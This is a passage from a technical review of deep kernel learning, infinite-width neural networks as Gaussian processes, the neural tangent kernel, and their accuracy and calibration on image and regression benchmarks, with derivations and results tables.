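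In principle, a large network may be able to avoid that penalty by mapping every training input to a feature equal to its observed output, noise included. The GP would then only have to fit a straight line, and could model the points as highly correlated without contradicting the data. The marginal likelihood would be high even if the network gave useless features for new inputs. So neither the constant −n/2 nor the reply shows whether deep kernels overfit. Wilson and colleagues accepted that maximising the marginal likelihood can overfit, and recommended choosing the training method to suit the problem.

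### Overfitting and poor calibration in practice

Ober and colleagues found clear overfitting in their experiments. On 200 points with one input variable, the deep kernel gave a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, and treated almost all pairs of points as nearly perfectly correlated. The same network without a GP overfitted less. On larger datasets, training on small random batches reduced the overfitting, apparently because the randomness makes extreme solutions less likely.

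They also trained models to predict people's ages from photographs (UTKFace) and to classify small images into ten categories (CIFAR-10). Except for accuracy, lower values are better:

| Model | Age error | Age NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.40 | 48.73 | 79% | 2.05 | 0.18 |
| Deep kernel, small batches | 0.38 | 4.74 | 79% | 1.13 | 0.15 |
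| Deep kernel, larger batches | 0.34 | 10.43 | 79% | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| GP on a frozen network, larger batches | 0.23 | 5.36 | 79% | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Neural network, weights sampled | 0.16 | −0.39 | 79% | 1.89 | 0.18 |
| Deep kernel, weights sampled | 0.16 | −0.42 | 78% | 1.11 | 0.13 |

The deep kernels in the second and third rows started from a trained network. On the age data, larger batches raised the bound on the log marginal likelihood from 1.03 to 1.43 per data point, but more than doubled the NLL on new photographs. Choosing between these models by marginal likelihood would have selected the one with worse error bars. On CIFAR-10, freezing the trained network and fitting only the GP gave better probabilities than continuing to train both. On the age data, the frozen network's results varied too much between runs for a firm comparison.

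*Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (Tran, Bonilla and colleagues, 2018) found poor calibration in three GP image classifiers, two of which used neural network features. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories, one was underconfident and two were overconfident. Adding a GP had not fixed the networks' calibration problems.

### Repairs

One fix is to average over the network's weights as well as over functions. Tran and colleagues approximated this with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during prediction and averages the results. Their model was considerably better calibrated than the earlier combinations and reached about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

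Ober and colleagues sampled the weights instead. On the 200-point problem, a thorough sampling method removed the overfitting, and the error bars widened away from the data. That method is too slow for large image datasets, so they used Langevin dynamics for those, which adds random noise to ordinary training steps and keeps many of the resulting networks. The last two rows of the table show the results. On the age data, the plain network with sampling performed almost as well as the deep kernel, so the GP added little there. On CIFAR-10, the sampled deep kernel was only slightly better than the one trained on small batches, and an ECE of 0.13 is still poor calibration.

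Another fix uses a single network but limits how it can distort distances between inputs. If the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a training image, the GP will be equally confident about both. Two methods, SNGP (2020) and DUE (2021), are designed to prevent this. They use networks whose layers add a correction to their input rather than replacing it, and they limit how strongly each layer can stretch its input. The output layer is an approximate GP, so a prediction needs only one pass through the network.

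Suppose the correction in each layer can change by at most half the distance between two inputs. The layer then multiplies that distance by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Different inputs can never become identical, but over ten layers the factor is only guaranteed to lie between about 0.001 and 58, so the features may still distort distances badly. Ober and colleagues noted that such methods also require tuning some settings on held-out data.

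Wilson and colleagues suggested changing the training objective to the conditional marginal likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts part of the training data given the rest. This is closer to predicting new data, and they reported that it can improve deep kernels, especially on small datasets. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) deals with small datasets by learning from many related prediction tasks, because fitting a whole network to one small set of molecules easily overfits.

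### Recent uses

A GP can use learned features from a large pretrained network without training that network through the marginal likelihood. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) does this for models of the forces between atoms. The method leaves the predictions of a pretrained model called MACE unchanged and fits a GP to its errors. Of the kernels compared, one built from MACE's internal features gave the lowest prediction error and NLL, and the best coverage for 90% intervals. Kernels from random networks and from hand-designed descriptions of the atoms were less accurate and less well calibrated, so the features need to come from training, although the GP can keep them fixed.

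*Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) similarly uses a GP to recalibrate a trained classifier, with a kernel that combines features from several of the classifier's layers. It avoids a deep GP on the grounds that uncertainty can build up from layer to layer until the error bars are too wide.

Deep GPs are used to emulate simulators whose behaviour changes across the input space, for which a single length-scale works badly. *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) applies deep GPs to models of the Earth system. *Generalized and Scalable Deep Gaussian Process Emulation* (2026) extends them to other kinds of output, including categories. For simulators with random output, one deep GP output can set the mean and another the logarithm of the noise variance,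 so the error bars can widen where the simulator is noisier.

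## Deep infinite-width networks as exact kernels

In a deep Gaussian process, the values in the hidden layers are unknown, and averaging over them has no exact formula. A deep neural network avoids this problem if every hidden layer is infinitely wide. Its hidden units are still random, but averaging over infinitely many of them gives a fixed similarity between any two inputs. The whole network then has a single kernel that can be computed one layer at a time, and the ordinary GP regression formulas apply.

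Neal had proved that a network with one hidden layer and random weights converges to a Gaussian process (GP) as its width goes to infinity. More than twenty years later, *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) independently extended this result to any number of layers. The resulting GP is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Soon afterwards, *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how an infinitely wide network changes during training. The NNGP gives the predictions of an infinite network under Bayes' rule, while the NTK gives its predictions after gradient descent. The two generally give different predictions and different error bars.

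### The kernel of a deep random network

Let every hidden layer have H units with activation function φ. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance σ_w²/H, and the biases are Gaussians with variance σ_b². For the first layer, which has d input variables, the weights have variance σ_w²/d. The weighted sum that enters a first-layer unit then has covariance

K₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d

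between two inputs x and x′.

Now take a unit in the next layer, and hold the first layer fixed for a moment. The unit's weighted sum is a combination of Gaussian weights, so its values at x and x′ are jointly Gaussian at any width. Their covariance is σ_b² plus σ_w² times the average of φ(u_j)φ(u_j′) over the H first-layer units, where u_j and u_j′ are the sums that enter unit j for the two inputs. In a finite network this average depends on which weights the random draw produced. Its fluctuations shrink like 1/√H, and in the limit it equals its expected value. Repeating the step for each layer gives

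K_l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)]

where u and u′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and the variances and covariance given by K_(l−1). With L hidden layers, K_L is the kernel of the network's output. It has only a few settings to choose: the depth, the activation function and the two variances.

In their main derivation, Lee and colleagues let the first layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. Real networks have layers of similar size, and at any finite width the units in a deeper layer are neither exactly Gaussian nor independent, so the usual central limit theorem does not apply. Matthews and colleagues proved convergence when all layers grow together, even at different rates. Their proof requires the activation function φ(u) to grow at most linearly in magnitude, as the ReLU and most other common activation functions do. This condition excludes, for example, a function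 that turns Gaussian inputs into Cauchy outputs.

Matthews and colleagues also checked how wide a network has to be in practice to behave like a GP. They ran long Monte Carlo simulations of finite Bayesian networks on six datasets and compared the predictions with those of the matching GP. The two agreed closely on five of the six. The simulations were feasible only for small problems, but Matthews and colleagues concluded that some published experiments with Bayesian deep networks would have given very similar results with a GP, and they recommended making this comparison routinely.

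### How depth changes similarity

For the ReLU the expectation has a closed form:

K_l(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(K_(l−1)(x, x) K_(l−1)(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where cos θ is the correlation between the two inputs in the previous layer, K_(l−1)(x, x′) divided by the square root.

Take two perpendicular inputs of length 1 with two input variables, and set σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0. For an input paired with itself, θ is zero and the formula returns the previous variance, so the variance stays at 1 through every layer. The correlation between the two inputs starts at zero. After one hidden layer it is 1/π, or 0.32, because ReLU outputs are never negative and therefore share a positive average. Further layers raise it again:

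| Hidden layers | Correlation between the outputs | Variance left at one input after a noiseless observation at the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 24% |

Under the ten-layer prior, an observation at one input removes most of the uncertainty at the other, even though the two inputs have nothing in common. The narrow error bars are correct given this prior, which assumes that the function hardly changes with the direction of the input. A modeller who chose the depth for other reasons may not have intended that assumption.

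A weight variance of 2 also keeps the output variance constant with depth in a ReLU network without biases, because each layer multiplies the output variance by σ_w²/2. After 20 layers, a weight variance of 1.5 reduces the output variance to 0.3% of its original value, while 2.5 multiplies it by 87.

Lee and colleagues explain that, with the tanh activation function, large depth can destroy the distinctions between inputs in two ways. If the biases dominate, all inputs become perfectly correlated, since they share the same biases. If the weights dominate, even similar inputs become less correlated, until every pair of different inputs has the same correlation. In both cases the kernel approaches a limit that contains no information about which inputs are close. The GP learns from the kernel's remaining difference from that limit, and once this difference is smaller than numerical precision,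 accuracy falls to chance. The kernel approaches the limit most slowly on the boundary between the two regimes, and the most accurate NNGPs had settings near it.

### Other architectures and software

Researchers soon derived the same kind of limit for other networks. Roman Novak and colleagues, and separately Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, derived it for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. The number of filters, or channels, takes the place of width. Greg Yang extended the result to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, and to a broad class of other architectures. Jiri Hron and colleagues covered attention layers, the main component of transformers, by letting the number of attention heads grow as well.

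Computing an NNGP kernel matrix takes one pass through the layers for every pair of data points, and 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion pairs. When the expectation has no closed form, Lee and colleagues calculate it in advance on a grid of variances and correlations, then interpolate. For fully connected networks, building the matrix this way usually takes less time than solving the GP equations. Neural Tangents, a Python library that Novak and colleagues released in 2019, computes both the NNGP kernel and the NTK from a description of the architecture.

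### The neural tangent kernel

The NNGP describes a network with random weights and then applies Bayes' rule. In practice, people train networks by gradient descent. To see what that does, write w for the list of all the weights and biases, w₀ for their starting values, and g(x) for the gradient of the output f(x) with respect to w. Near the start,

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)·(w − w₀)

This is a linear model in the weights, though still a nonlinear function of the input. The NTK is the inner product of two gradients:

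Θ(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same changes to the weights affect both outputs.

Suppose that training minimises half the sum of squared errors in very small steps, with learning rate η. The weights then move at the rate −η Σ g(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), summed over the training data. Multiplying by g(x) gives the rate at which the output changes at any input:

df(x)/dt = −η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

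This equation holds for a network of any width, as long as Θ is recomputed from the current weights at every moment. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit, Θ at random initialization converges to a fixed function and stays there throughout training, so it doesn't need to be recomputed.

A network with one hidden layer and one input variable shows why. Write it as

f(x) = (1/√H) Σ v_j φ(r_j x)

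where all the v_j and r_j start as standard Gaussians. The gradient with respect to r_j is v_j φ′(r_j x) x/√H, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The sum of the squares of these H entries stays about the same as H grows, so the length of g(x) does too. To change the output by 1, training therefore has to move the weights by a total distance that does not depend on the width. Spread over H units, that is a movement of about 1/√H per weight.

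With 10,000 hidden units, each weight moves by about 0.01 from a starting value of around 1, so the slopes φ′(r_j x) and the gradient hardly change. The output still changes by about 1, because the 10,000 contributions of about 0.0001 each have the same sign. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) make this argument precise for smooth activation functions in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*. They show that the largest entry in the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the r_j is of order √(log H / H), which bounds how fast the gradient can change as the weights move.

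A recursion also gives the limiting NTK. Starting from Θ₀ = K₀,

Θ_l(x, x′) = K_l(x, x′) + σ_w² Θ_(l−1)(x, x′) E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)]

The first term comes from training the last layer and the second from training all the layers before it. For the ReLU, the expectation is (π − θ)/2π, the probability that a unit is active for both inputs. In the example with perpendicular inputs, the NTK of a three-layer network is 4 between an input and itself and 1.06 between the two inputs, a correlation of 0.27. The correlation grows much more slowly with depth when all layers train, reaching only 0.32 after ten layers, compared with 0.87 for the NNGP kernel.

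### Solving the training dynamics

With a constant kernel, training on squared loss is a linear differential equation. Write Θ for the matrix of NTK values between training inputs, c(x) for the list of NTK values between x and the training inputs, and f₀ for the list of the network's starting outputs at the training inputs. After training for time t, the outputs at the training inputs are

y + e^(−ηΘt)(f₀ − y)

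Each eigenvector of Θ is a pattern of errors across the training points, and the error in that pattern shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. If the three-layer network is trained on the two perpendicular inputs, the eigenvalues are 5.06 for the average of the two outputs and 2.94 for their difference. When the error in the average has fallen to 1% of its starting value, 7% of the error in the difference remains. Jacot and colleagues suggested this as a reason to stop training early, since the patterns a network learns last are often mostly noise.

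If training continues until the errors vanish, the output at a new input is

f(x) = f₀(x) + c(x)ᵀ Θ⁻¹ (y − f₀)

This is the posterior mean of a GP with kernel Θ, no observation noise, and a prior mean equal to the network's random function at initialization.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that for a small enough learning rate, the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√H as the width H grows, and that this holds throughout training. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer behaved similarly to its linear approximation when trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but at a fixed width the gap grows with the size of the dataset. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in their *Lecture notes* on Gaussian processes and feature learning,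 describe both kernels as theories of "lazy learning", in which the trained weights stay close to where they started. The NNGP limit applies when there are few training examples compared with the number of units.

### What the spread of an ensemble measures

The NNGP's error bars come from the Bayesian posterior for an infinitely wide network with a Gaussian prior on its weights, so their coverage is guaranteed to be correct on average over that prior.

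A deep ensemble of infinitely wide networks works differently. Each member starts from its own random function f₀ and ends at the formula above. The starting functions are draws from the NNGP, and training transforms them linearly, so the trained functions are also Gaussian. Their mean is c(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹y. To find the spread in the three-layer example, suppose that there is one noiseless observation, y = 1, at the first input, and the user wants a prediction at the second. Since 1.06/4 = 0.27, each trained network predicts

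0.27 + f₀(second input) − 0.27 f₀(first input)

The starting values have variance 1 and correlation 0.60, so the variance of this prediction is 0.75. A Bayesian who started from the same random functions would subtract 0.60 times the value at the first input, which minimizes the variance, at 0.63. Gradient descent instead uses the NTK for the correction, although the starting functions have the NNGP covariance.

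| Predictive distribution | Prior variance | Mean at the second input | Variance there |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior | 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Infinite ensemble, all layers trained | 1 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Posterior of a GP with the NTK as its kernel | 4 | 0.27 | 3.72 |

The ensemble has the mean of the third model but far less variance. Lee et al. (2019) showed that the ensemble's distribution does not in general correspond to posterior sampling from any probabilistic model. One exception is when the two kernels are multiples of each other, as in a network with identity activations and no biases. They also trained 100 networks with three layers of 8,192 tanh units on 128 examples. The mean and spread of their predictions followed the infinite-width formulas throughout training and ended close to the NNGP posterior, though noticeably different from it.

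Two other training methods do give the NNGP posterior at infinite width. The first randomly initializes the network and then trains only the last layer, so the hidden layers serve only as random features. The tangent kernel of the last layer alone is the NNGP kernel, so training corrects each initial function using the same kernel that describes the distribution of initial functions. Each trained network is therefore an exact draw from the posterior. The second method is Langevin dynamics, the noisy form of training that Ober and colleagues used, with a penalty on the weights that represents the prior. Given enough time, the distribution of the weights converges to the Bayesian posterior.

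Approximate Bayesian methods can fail badly in the same limit. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022) cites a result by Beau Coker and colleagues on mean-field variational inference, a common approximation that treats the weights as independent in the posterior. For networks with erf units, the mean prediction converges to zero as the width grows, whatever the training data.

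### Turning an ensemble into a posterior

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a small change to training that removes the mismatch. The starting functions have covariance K, and the correction uses Θ, so they add a random function with covariance Θ − K to each network. For each member of the ensemble, the procedure is:

1. Draw the starting weights w₀ as usual.
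2. Draw a second, independent set of weights, and set those in the last layer to zero. Call the result w*.
3. Add δ(x) = g(x)·w* to the network's output, where g(x) is the gradient at w₀. This function stays fixed during training.
4. Train all the network's weights as usual.

At infinite width, δ is independent of the starting function, and the sum of the two is a draw from a GP with kernel Θ. Because δ never changes, adding it does not affect the gradients or, therefore, the NTK. The trained network is then an exact draw from the posterior of the GP with kernel Θ. In the three-layer example, δ has variance 3, which raises the prior variance from 1 to 4 and the final variance from 0.75 to 3.72. Adding δ takes little computation compared with training the ensemble.

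He and colleagues proved that the modified ensemble is never more confident than the standard one, which is never more confident than the NNGP posterior. In the example, much of the difference comes from the larger prior variance. Dividing the NTK by 4 reduces its prior variance to 1 and its final variance to 0.93, which is still the largest of the three. Wider error bars are not necessarily better calibrated. He and colleagues recommended their method mainly for cases where a standard ensemble is likely to be overconfident, for example because the data will change after training.

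Real measurements also contain noise, so the network should not fit them exactly. Penalising the squared distance between the trained weights and their starting values prevents an exact fit. Each ensemble member also needs fresh random noise added to its training outputs, or the ensemble will be too confident. Suppose that the prior variance at a training input is 4 and the noise variance is 1. The penalised network's output there ends at 0.2 times its starting value plus 0.8 times the observation. Over random starts, this has variance 0.2² × 4 = 0.16, but the correct posterior variance is 0.80. Adding noise of variance 1 to the observation contributes the missing 0.8² × 1 = 0.64.

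### Recent work on noise, starting values and single networks

Several papers had used the distance penalty on the assumption that a penalised wide network still behaves like its linear approximation. The earlier proofs did not cover this case, because they relied on the training error falling to zero. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, supplied the proof. They showed that the gradient of the penalised loss shrinks exponentially, since the penalty outweighs the network's own curvature once the layers are wide enough. With a penalty of strength β, training ends at

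f₀(x) + c(x)ᵀ (Θ + βI)⁻¹ (y − f₀)

so β plays the role of the noise variance.

This result still depends on the random starting function f₀, which makes a poor prior mean. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues remove this dependence by subtracting f₀ from the network's current output and adding any function m(x) that the modeller chooses. In the infinite-width limit, a single network trained this way gives the exact posterior mean for prior mean m, whatever its random start. The method requires storing a second copy of the weights. In one test, they trained a network on a sum of sine waves and used it as the prior mean for learning a related function. The network with this prior mean had lower error than one trained from scratch, especially with 20 or fewer training points. The method does not provide the posterior variance.

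Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, had already proposed a way to estimate the variance by gradient descent. The amount by which data reduce the variance at x equals

Σ λᵢ mᵢ(x)² + σ² (a sum of squares)

where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of Θ and mᵢ(x) is the posterior mean for an imaginary dataset whose outputs are the i-th eigenvector. An ordinary training run on those imaginary outputs gives mᵢ. The user trains one extra network for each of the largest eigenvalues and drops the other terms. Since every dropped term would have reduced the variance, the error bars come out too wide rather than too narrow. With five extra networks, the result looked similar to the exact posterior on a toy problem with one input variable, the only test in the paper.

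*Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) trains linearised versions of a finite network. In a linear model with standard Gaussian starting weights, the covariance of the starting functions is the tangent kernel, so the trained models are posterior samples without any added function. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) uses a single trained model to estimate the variance of an infinite standard ensemble, which is not a posterior variance.

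The difference may matter less when data are plentiful. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared how the two kinds of uncertainty scale with the amount of data, and found that one measure of spread agrees between the two for large datasets. Even with similar scaling, the intervals may differ in width at a particular input.

### Classification

The results so far concern squared loss. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood of the correct class, which breaks the argument for a constant kernel. If every training label gives one class a probability of 1, the network can always reduce the loss by making its outputs larger, so the weights never converge and eventually move far from their starting values. He et al. avoided this by treating class labels as numbers to predict with squared loss, then using held-out data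 to rescale the outputs into probabilities.

Plenk and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant under cross-entropy with either the distance penalty or label smoothing, which gives every class some probability in the training labels. With two classes and labels of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the best output is finite, at log 9 or about 2.2. They also trained four-layer networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits. The NTK diverged with ordinary labels and converged with label smoothing, though to values clearly different from those at the start. With a distance penalty of 0.01, it hardly changed, even in fairly narrow networks.

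Classification has no exact posterior formula, so Plenk and colleagues compared the ensemble with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior. They also approximated the ensemble's distribution by a Gaussian. Even when the starting functions had the NTK as their covariance, the ensemble was never more uncertain than the Laplace posterior. The shortfall in uncertainty has the same form as in regression when the ensemble members train without noise added to their outputs.

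## Measured accuracy and calibration of infinite-width networks

The kernel formulas let researchers test an infinitely wide network directly, instead of approximating it by training a very wide one. Most of the tests between 2019 and 2023 used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The images fall into ten categories, so random guessing is about 10% accurate.

### Accuracy on images

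Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to compute the NTK of a convolutional network exactly. Their best kernel came from an 11-layer network with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before classification. The kernel classified 77% of the test images correctly, 10 percentage points more than the best earlier GP with a fixed kernel. It was about 6 points less accurate than a finite network of the same design, trained without extras such as altered copies of the images. Estimating the kernel from a network of practical size, instead of computing it exactly, made it much less accurate.

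Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* and found that which kind of network did better depended on the architecture. Infinite fully connected networks beat finite ones, even when the finite ones were trained with a high learning rate, a penalty on large weights and early stopping. Only averaging an ensemble closed the gap, which suggests that finite networks did worse mainly because each one kept some randomness from its starting weights. Finite convolutional networks with pooling beat their infinite-width kernels, and ensembles of them did so by a wide margin. Without pooling, the kernels were ahead until Lee and colleagues combined the weight penalty with early stopping, which improved the finite networks by 10 to 15 points. Finite convolutional networks win partly because they can learn features.

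The NNGP was usually more accurate than the NTK, although it corresponds to training only the last layer. It also used about half as much memory and computation as the NTK. Both kernels took a lot of computation with pooling, because every pixel of one image must be compared with every pixel of another. Sixty thousand images have about 60 million pixels, and computing the kernel for all pairs typically took 1,200 GPU hours.

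### Calibration on CIFAR-10

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, measured how well calibrated these models' probabilities are. They gave each of the ten classes its own function, drawn from the NNGP, and converted the ten values for an image into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one. With the softmax, the posterior has no exact formula, so they sampled from it by Monte Carlo. This took so much computation that they limited the convolutional networks to one or two hidden layers without pooling.

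Each GP had a matching finite network with the same depth, activation function and weight variances. Adlam and colleagues tuned only its width, learning rate and training time. They also trained a convolutional network with all its settings tuned separately:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 48.7% | 0.209 | 0.711 | 1.74 |
| Fully connected NNGP | 51.8% | 0.072 | 0.629 | 1.40 |
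| Convolutional network | 57.6% | 0.283 | 0.685 | 2.18 |
| Convolutional NNGP | 60.9% | 0.031 | 0.519 | 1.12 |
| Convolutional network, all settings tuned | 63.2% | 0.265 | 0.605 | 2.12 |

The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors of all ten class probabilities. Giving every class a probability of 10% would result in a Brier score of 0.9 and an NLL of 2.30. The matching convolutional network was right more than half the time, but its NLL was barely better than 2.30 because it gave its wrong predictions such high probabilities. Tuning the network separately made it more accurate than the GP but barely improved the network's calibration.

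The GP and the matching network start from the same prior over functions, apart from the effect of finite width. Adlam and colleagues therefore concluded that the network's overconfidence comes partly from training, which produces a single setting of the weights. The comparison puts the finite networks at one disadvantage, because their outputs were not rescaled using held-out data, a correction that often fixes a trained network's calibration on ordinary test images.

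All the models in the table are also inaccurate by the standards of the time. Adlam and colleagues trained a finite network for another experiment in the same paper, and it reached about 94% accuracy.

### Corrupted images

Calibration on ordinary test images may not last when the images change. Adlam and colleagues added artificial fog at five levels of intensity. At the middle level, the convolutional NNGP was 44.5% accurate with an ECE of 0.030, and the fully tuned network was 48.0% accurate with an ECE of 0.333. In the heaviest fog, the NNGP was 28.9% accurate with an ECE of 0.134, and the network was 30.1% accurate with an ECE of 0.472. Assigning 10% to each of the ten classes gives an NLL of 2.30. In the heaviest fog, the NNGP's NLL was slightly better than that, at 2.20, and the network's was far worse, at 4.11.

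To cover more kinds of corruption, they switched to a faster method that treats the class labels as numbers to predict. The GP regression formulas then give each class a mean and a variance, and the confidence in a class is the probability that its value is the largest. For example, if two classes have means of 0.6 and 0.4, the confidence in the first is 76% when both standard deviations are 0.2 and 99.8% when both are 0.05. These confidences were well calibrated, even though they are not the posterior of any model of the classes. Across all the corruptions, the convolutional NNGP had a median accuracy of 65.9% and a median ECE of 0.046. A GP with the squared exponential kernel had a similar ECE, 0.052, but was only 56.6% accurate.

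On the most severe corruptions, the convolutional NNGP had better Brier scores and ECEs than every method in a 2019 benchmark, including deep ensembles. Adlam and colleagues said they had not compared it with stronger baselines that appeared while they were preparing the paper.

### Unfamiliar images

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 should have low confidence on photographs of house numbers, because none of its classes is correct for them. On a dataset of such photographs, the convolutional NNGP's average confidence was 46%, compared with 72% for the matching network. On CIFAR-100, whose categories also differ from CIFAR-10's, the averages were 47% and 81%.

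Some of this difference arises because the GP was less confident about all images, not just unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of about 60% on the ordinary test images. If the network was overconfident at every confidence level, its average there was about 86%. Both models' confidence therefore fell by roughly 14 or 15 points on the house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the GP's confidence fell more, by about 13 points compared with 5 for the network.

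D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argued that Bayes' rule does not guarantee high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data rule one out, no uncertainty remains at any input, however unfamiliar. A GP with the squared exponential kernel is uncertain away from the data, but only because its prior variance is the same everywhere and observations reduce it only nearby.

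In an infinite ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the pixel values by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant. Observing the output for one photograph without noise therefore determines the prediction for that photograph at any brightness, and the output for a completely black image has zero prior variance.

D'Angelo and Henning avoided approximations by using exact GP regression on small problems. In one test, they trained a model on 1,000 examples to distinguish two handwritten digits. They then compared the least uncertain clothing image with the most uncertain test digit, and the clothing image had the lower standard deviation. Because they chose these extremes, the comparison doesn't show how often this happens. On problems with two input variables, networks with cosine or bump-shaped units gave uncertainty much like that of the squared exponential kernel,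 and finite networks sampled by Monte Carlo closely resembled their infinite versions.

They also pointed out that predicting well can conflict with flagging unfamiliar inputs. On data from a periodic function, a GP with a periodic kernel had a squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for one with a squared exponential kernel. The periodic GP was also confident far outside the range of the data. That confidence is justified if the function keeps repeating, but it means the error bars can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

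### Small datasets and pretrained features

Infinite-width networks did well on small regression problems. Adlam and colleagues tested a fully connected NNGP on eight standard datasets with 308 to 11,934 examples, including one for predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They compared it with a squared exponential GP, deep ensembles and two other approximate Bayesian networks, and it had the lowest or joint-lowest error on five of the eight datasets.

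The NNGP's error bars were less impressive. It had the best NLL on only two datasets, while the squared exponential GP had the best on three. When only these two models are compared, each had the better NLL on four datasets. On a yacht-drag dataset, the NNGP had a lower error than the squared exponential GP (0.41 versus 0.60) but a worse NLL (1.07 versus 0.49).

Adlam and colleagues tried to get higher accuracy on images by adding infinitely wide layers to a network that had already learned its features. They froze the weights of a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and used its features as the inputs to an NNGP. The table gives medians over all the corruptions of CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling divides a network's outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data.

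| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary last layer | 80.2% | 0.160 | 1.52 |
| Ensemble of finite last layers | 81.2% | 0.154 | 1.41 |
| Ensemble with dropout and temperature scaling | 81.3% | 0.028 | 0.57 |
| Infinite-width last layers | 81.3% | 0.025 | 0.59 |
| Infinite-width last layers, 1,000 training images | 75.8% | 0.062 | 0.75 |
| Whole network retrained, no GP | 89.4% | 0.015 | 0.32 |
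| Whole network retrained, infinite-width last layers | 89.6% | 0.022 | 0.37 |

The infinite-width layers were far better calibrated than an ordinary last layer and roughly matched the best combination of other methods, without an ensemble. They did better than that combination under the corruptions where calibration was worst. A squared exponential kernel on the same features gave very similar results, so the benefit came mostly from using a GP rather than from the infinite-width kernel. Retraining the whole network on CIFAR-10 helped more than any change to the last layers, and after that the GP no longer improved the median calibration.

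### Five million examples

The accuracy of the pure kernels was limited partly by how much data they could handle. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, split the kernel matrix into blocks, computed the blocks on many GPUs and solved the regression equations with conjugate gradients. Their largest run had five million examples. Its matrix took up about 100 terabytes on disk, even though only half of a symmetric matrix has to be stored. Most of the work was computing the matrix. For CIFAR-10 alone, their best kernel type needs around 300 GPU hours, while a squared exponential kernel needs less than a minute.

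They used some of this capacity to enlarge the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold with altered copies of its images, such as flipped, cropped or recoloured ones. Finite networks routinely train on such copies.

| Architecture | Best earlier kernel | Kernel with 20 times the images | Finite network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 62.4% | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 73.2% | 81.3% | 85.6% |
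| Convolutional, with pooling | 89.8% | 91.2% | 96.0% |

The 91.2% was a record for a fixed-kernel method. Deep kernel machines, which learn the similarity matrices of their hidden layers, have since reached 92.7% and then 94.5%. When the training set included altered copies, finite networks were more accurate than kernels in every row, including the fully connected one, where kernels had led in 2020. On a newer test set of similar photographs, the accuracy of the kernel with pooling fell by almost 12 points to 79.4%, while the finite network's fell by 6.

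To study the effect of more data, Adlam and colleagues trained on millions of artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10. The squared error fell as a power of the number of training examples, with exponents from about 0.04 to 0.13. The exponents were larger for better kernels and for test images that more closely resembled the training data. Even at an exponent of 0.13, ten times as much data reduces the squared error by only 26%, and halving the error takes about 200 times as much. At 0.04, a tenfold increase reduces the error by only 9%.

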